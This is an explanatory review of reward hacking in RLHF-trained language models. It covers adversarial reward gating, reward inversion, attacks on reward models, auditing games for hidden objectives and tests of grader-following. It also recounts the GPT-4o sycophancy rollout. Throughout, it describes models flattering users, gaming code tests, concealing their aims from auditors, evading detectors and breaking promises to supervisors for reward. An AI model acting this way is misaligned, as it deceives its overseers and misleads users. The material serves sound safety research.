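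The Auditor is a small network with 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads the hidden layer because the score alone barely distinguishes exploits from genuine responses. In a test with 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 on the genuine responses and 0.89 on the exploits. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

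The two models train in alternation:

1. The Hacker updates five times for each update of the Auditor.
2. After 200 steps, the Auditor updates only while its average estimate for the Hacker's responses is above 0.5, meaning that the Hacker is fooling it.
3. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, which stops it from chasing every small fluctuation.
4. A store of up to 1,000 past exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting old tricks.

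#### Choosing the exploits

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are the responses that people preferred in the original comparisons. Its exploits come from the Hacker, but not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit. When Beigi and colleagues checked, the verified share was 71%. They therefore selected examples with the score

S = (1 − C)·G

C measures how well a response lines up with the local preference direction, the direction in the reward model's activations that represents preference for that prompt. G identifies suspiciously high rewards without using this direction. S is therefore high when a response gets a high reward without matching the reward model's usual pattern of preference.

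Selecting examples this way gave an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.82 across three kinds of exploitation. Using G alone gave 0.78, and using all of the Hacker's responses gave 0.74. Using labels checked against task metrics gave 0.80, so the automatic selection worked at least as well as checked labels in these tests.

The researchers also checked whether the Auditor had learned only the preference direction. They built a test set in which exploits aligned well with that direction and genuine responses aligned poorly. On this set, the score of a classifier based on the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than guessing, while the full Auditor's fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

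The labels for the training exploits come from the reward model's own activations rather than from hand labelling, and the genuine examples include whatever people preferred. If people often preferred flattering answers, the Auditor learns to classify flattery as genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA can miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from faults in the preference data.

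#### Gating the reward

In the second stage, the Auditor no longer changes, and the policy trains on the gated reward

r(x, y) · A(h)^γ

with the usual KL penalty. The exponent γ controls how severely the gate treats suspicion. With γ = 2 and a score of 0.9, a response with A = 0.89 keeps a reward of 0.71, while one with A = 0.21 keeps only 0.04. In the experiments, genuine responses kept 79–82% of their reward and exploits 5–7%.

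A multiplicative gate works only if scores are positive. A response with a score of −2 and A = 0.2 would get a gated reward of −0.08, so the gate would raise the reward of a suspicious response. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, a developer has to rescale the scores first. Multiplication has an advantage over subtracting a penalty because it reduces the highest rewards the most. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a separate study of coding tasks, found that a multiplicative discount on suspected hacks worked better than an additive one for the same reason.

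Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs of visible tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with those of a weak Auditor trained on randomly chosen exploit examples:

| Measure | Ordinary PPO | Gate with weak Auditor | Gate with full Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
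| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| Average length | 347 tokens | 238 tokens | 157 tokens |
| Code gaming | 61.3% | 39.6% | 18.4% |

The full method also outperformed Adv-RM and the other baselines. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses came closer, but it left code gaming 13.9 points higher than the gate did. Under ordinary PPO, true performance on the coding task collapsed soon after the policy discovered the tests, and on the length task it peaked early and then declined. With the gate, true performance kept improving or stayed close to the proxy reward.

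### How accurate is the Auditor?

The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates that look much better:

| Exploit | Genuine responses flagged | Exploits missed | Lowest AUC consistent with these rates | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Length | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
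| Code gaming | 5.6% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

These figures cannot describe the same test set. For sycophancy, 93.2% of genuine responses and 91.4% of exploits fall on the correct side of the threshold. A genuine response and an exploit that are both on the correct side are also in the right order relative to each other. At least 0.932 × 0.914, or 85%, of all such pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC would have to be at least 0.85.

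The lower figures may come from a harder test. In the test with 500 responses of each kind, the genuine responses came from the preference data, so they had different authors from the exploits. An Auditor could do well partly by recognising who wrote a response. A better test would include good responses written by the trained policy, because the gate must not penalise those.

Even the better error rates would give many false alarms if exploits were rare. If 1% of responses were exploits, only about 12% of the responses flagged by the sycophancy Auditor would be exploits. False alarms matter less for a gate than for a system that stops training, because the gate only reduces the reward of the flagged response. But the gate also reorders good responses. Among genuine responses about sycophancy, the rank correlation between the original and gated rewards was only 0.58.

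#### Weak transfer to and from code gaming

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. For transfer to or from code gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, which is close to guessing.

The exploits themselves transferred more readily. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. So a policy that learns one exploit may also learn another that its Auditor can hardly detect.

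Training on all three exploits together largely solved this for those three, with results of 39.2% for sycophancy, 165 tokens for length and 21.4% for code gaming. An exploit left out of the training could differ from these three as much as code gaming differs from sycophancy.

### Does the gate prevent exploitation?

In this experiment, training added very little sycophancy, with a rate of 36.4% compared with the starting policy's 36.2%. The code gaming rate of 18.4% was a large improvement on 61.3%, but it was still more than four times the starting rate.

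It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from detecting exploits. The weak Auditor had an average AUC of 0.58, yet gating with it achieved 64% of the full method's reduction in sycophancy, 57% of its reduction in length and 51% of its reduction in code gaming. A gate reduces the total reward, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, so the policy may simply have stayed closer to the reference model. The gate may also favour responses that resemble the preference data, whether or not the others are exploits. Researchers could separate these effects from detection by comparing the Auditor with a gate that reduces every reward by the same proportion.

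The full Auditor adds a substantial benefit over the weak one, and the ablations support this. Across the ways of choosing training exploits, a higher AUC generally went with less exploitation. Detection therefore probably helps reduce exploitation, but by less than a comparison with PPO alone suggests.

Success also depends on tuning γ, which worked best at 2 for sycophancy and length and at 3 for code gaming. Larger values started to suppress genuine quality. Beigi and colleagues could find the best values because they had separate measures of the true outcome. A developer without such measures would have to guess or pay for human labels.

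#### GPT-4o's verdicts and human preference

Beigi and colleagues also measured usefulness, since a policy can have fewer known exploits without being one that people prefer. They used win rates judged by GPT-4o, overlap with reference texts, and the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt. All of these improved or held up well with the gate.

The programming measure is good evidence of correct code, and the sycophancy test also has known answers. Win rates judged by GPT-4o are much weaker evidence of human preference, because GPT-4o may share the reward model's errors. Asking people to compare a few hundred responses from the gated policy, the PPO policy and the starting policy would be a much more direct test.

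### Freezing the Auditor

Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor so that the policy has a stable reward to learn from. They expect the Auditor to stay reliable because it was trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it, and the policy should exploit the reward model less aggressively than the Hacker did. The Hacker and the policy also start from the same model, so they are more likely to find similar exploits. The reward model doesn't change either, so its activations keep the same meaning.

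However, under the gated reward, the policy gains about as much from evading the Auditor as the Hacker did. Suppose a response scores 0.9, and rewording it raises the Auditor's estimate from 0.2 to 0.9. The Hacker would gain 0.5 · log(0.9/0.2), or 0.75 points. With γ = 2, the policy would gain 0.9 · (0.9² − 0.2²), or 0.69. The policy's KL penalty is only 0.05, half of the Hacker's, so if their rewards are on the same scale, the policy can move further from the starting point and may reach responses that the Hacker never produced.

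The policy also has an easier task than the Hacker did, because the Auditor is frozen during the final run. When the Hacker found a way past the Auditor, the Auditor could learn from it, but a trick that succeeds in the final run keeps working. Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and a frozen Auditor is a one-time fix as well. The gated reward is another learned proxy, and training against it raises the general problem of optimising against a detector.

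The final runs did not show this problem, which is evidence that the Auditor stayed reliable throughout them. They don't show how long that would last in a longer run or against a more capable policy. A developer could check by sampling new responses at several checkpoints and labelling those the Auditor rates as genuine. If the share of exploits among them rises, the Auditor is becoming less reliable.

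ARA requires a fixed reward model and access to its activations, so it suits developers who control the whole pipeline. It took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, and Beigi and colleagues list the added complexity of adversarial training as a limitation.

### Exploits that the search did not find

A long list of exploits proves that a reward model is unsafe to maximise, but it is weak evidence of how many remain, because a search can find 1,000 versions of one trick. Some searches also stop at a preset limit. *ARES* (2026), another method for finding and repairing failures, stops by default after 4,000 successes or 15,000 attempts, so the number of failures it finds depends partly on that limit.

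The rate at which new kinds of exploit appear is more informative. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 finds by kind, and 20 of them are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next find will be of a new kind is then about 20/1,000, or 2%, by the standard Good–Turing estimate. This estimate applies only if the same search continues, and it doesn't cover exploits that the search cannot reach.

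Other searches find more exploits than Adv-RM, which does not search outside natural language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did, and all 800 responses from one of its attacks scored higher than GPT-5's answers on the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2.

A reward model may be exploitable even when an adversarial search finds no exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that score each step of a mathematical argument. They searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed arguments. For one reward model, built on Qwen, the strings lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet a policy trained against this reward model learned to exploit it by writing so little that there was hardly anything to mark wrong. Overall, trained policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving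 fewer than 4% of the problems.

The same caution applies to Adv-RM's result that attacks stopped working after two rounds, because the reward model may have become robust only to that kind of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether robustness carries over to other attacks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once, then tested it on those and on one they had left out.

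| Attack | In the training? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The attack left out of training still succeeded almost every time, although it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The researchers also warn that a smaller limit on the number of edits would have made all the models look more robust than they were.

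Partial robustness can still be useful. When Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies, those trained against the more robust reward model moved less from their starting point. Gemini 3 Flash rated their responses better 46% of the time and those of the ordinary RLHF policies better 40–43% of the time, with ties making up the rest. This gain is modest, and the judge was again a model rather than a person.

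These results suggest that developers should reserve at least one search method for testing and not use its results in retraining. If a developer retrains a reward model on the exploits one adversary found and then tests it with the same adversary, a low success rate mostly shows that the retraining worked on familiar attacks. A different adversary with a different objective and a large search budget provides a harder test. Even if that adversary finds no exploits, the policy may still find some, because its training run is the longest search the reward model will face.

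## Auditing the trained model for what it learned to pursue

A developer who missed an exploit before training can still look for it in the trained policy. An auditor may want to know which features training rewarded and whether the policy learned a more general aim that explains them. For example, a policy that flatters users may have acquired flattery as a habit, or it may produce whatever it has learned that graders reward, in which case its behaviour could change when the grader does.

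### Inferring the reward from the change in behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from the policy's responses to the reward that would explain them. Their method needs samples from the policy before and after RLHF but no access to the reward model, unlike ARA's Auditor, which reads the reward model's hidden layer. It assumes that training reached the optimal policy for some reward r, and solves the formula for that policy, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/λ), for the reward:

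r(x, y)/λ = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are padded, and training raises this to 60% without changing anything else. Padded answers have become 3 times as probable and plain ones half as probable, so training must have rewarded padded answers more than plain ones by λ · log 6, or about 1.8λ. The method recovers what training rewarded, whether or not people value it.

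An auditor who can read both policies' probabilities could calculate the ratio directly. To manage with samples alone, and to get a reward that they can take apart, Beigi and colleagues train a separate network R:

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy.
2. Let R score all five.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities that each response is the trained policy's, using exp(Rᵢ) / (sum of exp(Rⱼ) over the five).
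4. Adjust R to raise the probability of the correct one.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that response i came from the trained policy is proportional to π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x). All five responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and does not need to be calculated. If R gives one response a score of 2 and the others 0, the implied chance that this response came from the trained policy is 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

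Beigi and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter policies trained against five known reward models. The rank correlations between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged 0.865. The abstract reports the highest, 0.89. Of the responses that one reward ranked in the top tenth, where exploits tend to be, the other ranked 89–93% there too.

New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original trained policies, as judged by GPT-4, so their responses were nearly as good. But the policies still differed. In one comparison, the KL divergence from the original trained policy was 0.024 for the new policy and 0.046 for the untrained starting policy, so by that measure the new policy had moved only about half the distance to the original.

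### Splitting the reward into features

A single score doesn't tell an auditor why a response earned it. IR³ therefore applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector of activations as the sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. R calculates its score from its last hidden vector h by a weighted sum, so splitting h also splits the score:

- R = w · h + b
- h ≈ sum of fᵢ · dᵢ, plus a constant
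- R ≈ sum of ωᵢ · fᵢ, plus a constant, where ωᵢ = w · dᵢ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction, and ωᵢ is how many points the feature adds to the score per unit of activity. The SAE's training penalises errors in the score as well as errors in h, so that the dictionary keeps the features that affect the reward.

To find suspicious features, Beigi and colleagues start with responses that they already know to be exploits. They average each feature's contribution ωᵢ · fᵢ over these responses, call the result H̄ᵢ, and compare it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its contribution over ordinary data:

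Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

They flag a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ exceeds 2. For example, a padding feature that normally contributes 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has an index of 3 if it contributes 0.7 on the known exploits. A relevance feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, has an index of only 0.33. It contributes a lot to the score, but about as much for other responses as for exploits.

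This threshold is strict because it compares an average with the spread of individual responses. If a feature is five standard deviations above normal in a fifth of the known exploits and normal in the rest, its index is 1 and the test doesn't flag it. An auditor should therefore sort exploits by kind before running the test.

The combined contribution of the flagged features then serves as a detector. The table compares its AUROC with those of the proxy reward and a simple rule for each kind of exploit, such as length.

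| Exploit | Proxy reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation against a gold reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These are good results, but they depend on having about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated exploits. The method adds detail about a known exploit. For excessive length, it flagged 22 features, which fell into wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding, according to GPT-4o's descriptions.

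The researchers also retrained policies with the flagged features subtracted from the reward. On the task with a gold reward model, the gap between proxy and gold scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold score rose from 3.52 to 4.38. On safety prompts, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Both tests measured the kinds of exploit the researchers had supplied as examples, so they don't show whether the policies had switched to other exploits.

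### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour never fully determines a reward. Beigi and colleagues prove that adding the same amount f(x) to the reward for every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs it. Doubling both the reward and λ also leaves the policy unchanged. Reward comparisons are therefore meaningful only between responses to the same prompt, and only up to a scale.

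The feature index compares known exploits with ordinary data from other prompts. If all the examples of excessive caution concern weapons, the index could flag a feature that only detects the topic, because the training of R doesn't limit how many points a topic adds. Comparing the exploits with ordinary responses to the same prompts would avoid this problem.

Samples also contain no information about responses that neither policy writes, so two reward functions can match on every observed response but differ on all others. And if padded answers nearly always contain lists, auditors can't tell from the data whether training rewarded the padding or the lists.

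Even perfect knowledge of both policies' probabilities would leave a further ambiguity. One policy might put chocolate in its recipes because training made this a habit, and another because it has learned that reward models score chocolate highly. The two would behave identically on recipes, and the same reward would explain both. They would behave differently only in a new situation, such as when the second policy encounters evidence that reward models now score cinnamon higher.

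### A blind auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an aim of this second kind. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. Four teams then investigated it without knowing how it had been trained. The training had three parts:

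1. The model read synthetic news articles, memos and paper abstracts about 52 invented flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong, and penalise advice to see a doctor.
2. Demonstrations and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws.
3. Further training taught it to conceal this when questioned, including under adversarial prompts.

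The researchers checked that the model had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. It also began to exploit the five flaws left out of the second step. When a news article in the prompt described a new flaw in reward models, the model often exploited that flaw too. It did this more than it followed similar articles about other groups' preferences. A model trained without the synthetic documents did this much less.

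To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and identify more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | SAE features and prefill attacks | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
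| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Nothing: it failed | 14+ | 70+ |

In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues it. Team 3, which had the model's weights but never used them, opened with a fake private note in which the model reminded itself what not to mention. About 11% of the sampled continuations mentioned RLHF or reward models.

Team 1 was a single researcher who fed the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active features. One of these features was also active on the synthetic documents. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but without the training data it could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly.

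#### What the successes depended on

All three successful teams solved the game by finding the synthetic documents. These made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts that the teams received, or about 450, but each stated part of the answer in plain English. Ordinary RLHF leaves no such documents behind. A policy learns what its reward model overrates from many small rewards, and no text in the training data says so. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data. (The training in concealment may have made it unrealistically hard in another way.)

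Team 1's speed is also weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because its time was the fastest individual result from a larger group. Anthropic had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, so the organisers made that person a separate team.

Marks and colleagues later found that an auditor could have succeeded without the SAE. They used a small language model, unrelated to the audited one, to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a synthetic document ranked 20th. SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation with a chocolate-filled recipe. Similarity search usually failed in those cases because a recipe doesn't resemble an article about reward models, but SAE features linked the two.

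Among the other techniques, asking the model to complete a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour revealed crucial information 11.4% of the time. Letting it write the user's side of a conversation did so 1.2% of the time, and adding random noise to its activations did so less than 1% of the time.

### Replication and newer tools

Even these rates depended on how well the model had learned to hide its aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, but used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Before concealment training, an automated interrogator easily got the model to confess. Afterwards, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answers. The third-person and user's-side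 techniques also stopped working, although the concealment training had not included them.

One SAE feature activated both on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited a flaw, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The SAE was trained on the original Llama and not on those documents, so an auditor might not need to train a new one for every model. But in the original model, the feature mainly activated on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know what the model had learned to pursue.

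In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the dictionary of features with two language models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction worse. On an automated benchmark, AI auditors with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than auditors with other tools, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data. That removes part of the artificial help in Anthropic's game, though the tool still requires access to the model's activations, which Team 4 didn't have. The two language models are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to describe them truthfully, so the researchers check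 important findings by other methods.

Simpler tools may be enough for some audits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with the same neurons in the original. Like IR³, this method looks for what training changed, but in the weights instead of the responses. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted. Single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

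All these audits looked for something researchers had deliberately planted. Methods that succeed at this may not work on an RLHF-trained model, as Wen and colleagues found with their probe.

### Measuring whether a policy follows its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published a test for a general tendency to follow the grader, which they applied to checkpoints from a real training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information the model has absorbed and acts on. A grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test, or a monitor after release.

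Reward-seeking is not the same as exploitation. A policy can exploit a reward model out of habit, without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking policy can behave perfectly well for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell it apart from a policy that does what its developers intend, an auditor has to change what the policy believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues do this with two copies of the same model:

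1. They fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards a feature f and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each one's output has the feature.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

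grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other authority opposes it) − rate of f (grader opposes f, other authority prefers it)

In one set of tests, f was a harmless programming style, building a list in a single expression instead of with a loop. If the first copy did this 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points, indicating that the policy followed the grader. The gap would be negative for a policy that followed users instead, and about zero for one that ignored both.

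The other authority is necessary because a model that learns what one authority wants may infer that others want it too. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that then read documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and followed it. Similarly, a policy that learns only that graders like a feature might adopt it because it believes users like it too. Documents in which graders and users disagree about the feature rule out this explanation.

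The researchers use fine-tuning because models may distrust a preference stated in the prompt or treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted the code that users were supposed to want.

#### The trend across o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of programming style, tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. So training seems to have increased the influence of the grader in particular.

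Programming style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
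| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. A policy that followed its developer's preference would have broken more promises in the second column than in the first, but the late checkpoint broke more in the first. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

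Tests of the measure have mostly supported it. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please one authority (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which one each model favoured. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on list-building style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The researchers acknowledge that the documents might have favoured the grader in some way they didn't notice. Such a bias would affect the size of a gap more than its growth, since every checkpoint received the same kind of documents.

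The study concerns graders in general and did not isolate a reward model trained on human comparisons. For example, the documents in the tests of programming style described an automatic code grader. RLHF might produce the same tendency, because following the grader is a good strategy under any reward, but nobody has shown this with the method yet. The checkpoints come from one training run before safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves.

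### When a good result reflects a guess about the audit

An audit is a form of grading, so if a policy does what it expects the grader to reward, its behaviour during an audit depends on what it expects the auditor to reward. For example, of two copies of the late o3 checkpoint, the one that had learned that honesty is rewarded broke promises in 9% of cases, and the other did so in 87%. An auditor who tested only the first copy would have reported the 9% rate.

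An auditor can therefore learn very little from a good score. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a policy is reward-seeking. If reward-seeking and well-intentioned policies both pass the audit 95% of the time, the chance is still 20% after a pass. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A policy that gave the same answer without writing down why would be harder to catch.

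The strongest case for interpretability as an audit tool is that activations may contain what the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions of activations showed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies cheating by AI agents, and probes that detect it. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and cheating on agents' tasks is a different problem from exploiting a learned reward model.

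Anthropic's interpretability team is more cautious about its own monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that tools for translating activations into text now underlie Anthropic's production monitors, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that should pay off within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a less dependable way to monitor them. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

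Until such monitors improve, auditors can use the paired design to compare a policy's behaviour under opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A small difference is better evidence that the policy learned the intended goals than a high score under one belief. But a policy that pads or flatters regardless of what it believes the grader rewards would also show a small difference.

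## Two failures that reached users: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5 models

Most of the audits described so far were experiments in which researchers had planted a fault or had labels to check against. OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that arose by accident and reached ChatGPT users. An update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. From November 2025, the GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. In both cases, OpenAI released a faulty model after people there had noticed something odd.

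### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates ChatGPT by testing many small changes to training separately, then combining them into one model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

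A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the old mixture of rewards scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below an equally useful plain one, and each of three changes adds 0.1 points for flattery. With a KL weight λ of 0.1 and any one change, training still lowers the odds of the flattering answer to 0.37 times their level in the starting policy. With all three changes, it raises them to 2.7 times that level.

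Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Such a reward model would be unusual because it would learn from ratings of single responses rather than comparisons between two.

Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

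- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off.

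None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. When good metrics conflicted with a few people's impressions, the company relied on the metrics.

OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If that is right, people had identified the fault before launch, and the failure lay in how much weight OpenAI gave their warning.

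The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

The rollback from HH reduced the flattery but did not end it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

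### Why a test of approval could not expose the fault

Training made the model more likely to write responses that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Because both training and testing relied on user approval, any quality that users overrate would be rewarded in training and then improve the model's test results.

If worse advice lowers approval by 2 percentage points and added flattery raises it by 5, the test shows a gain of 3 points. The margin of error is about 1.4 points with 10,000 ratings for each version, and about 0.14 with a million. More ratings make the developer more confident in the 3-point gain, but they can't separate the effect of the flattery from the effect of the advice.

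There is now good evidence that flattery raises approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic answer to an invented dilemma. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

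| Change with the sycophantic model | Invented dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who saw only the first row would have released the sycophantic model.

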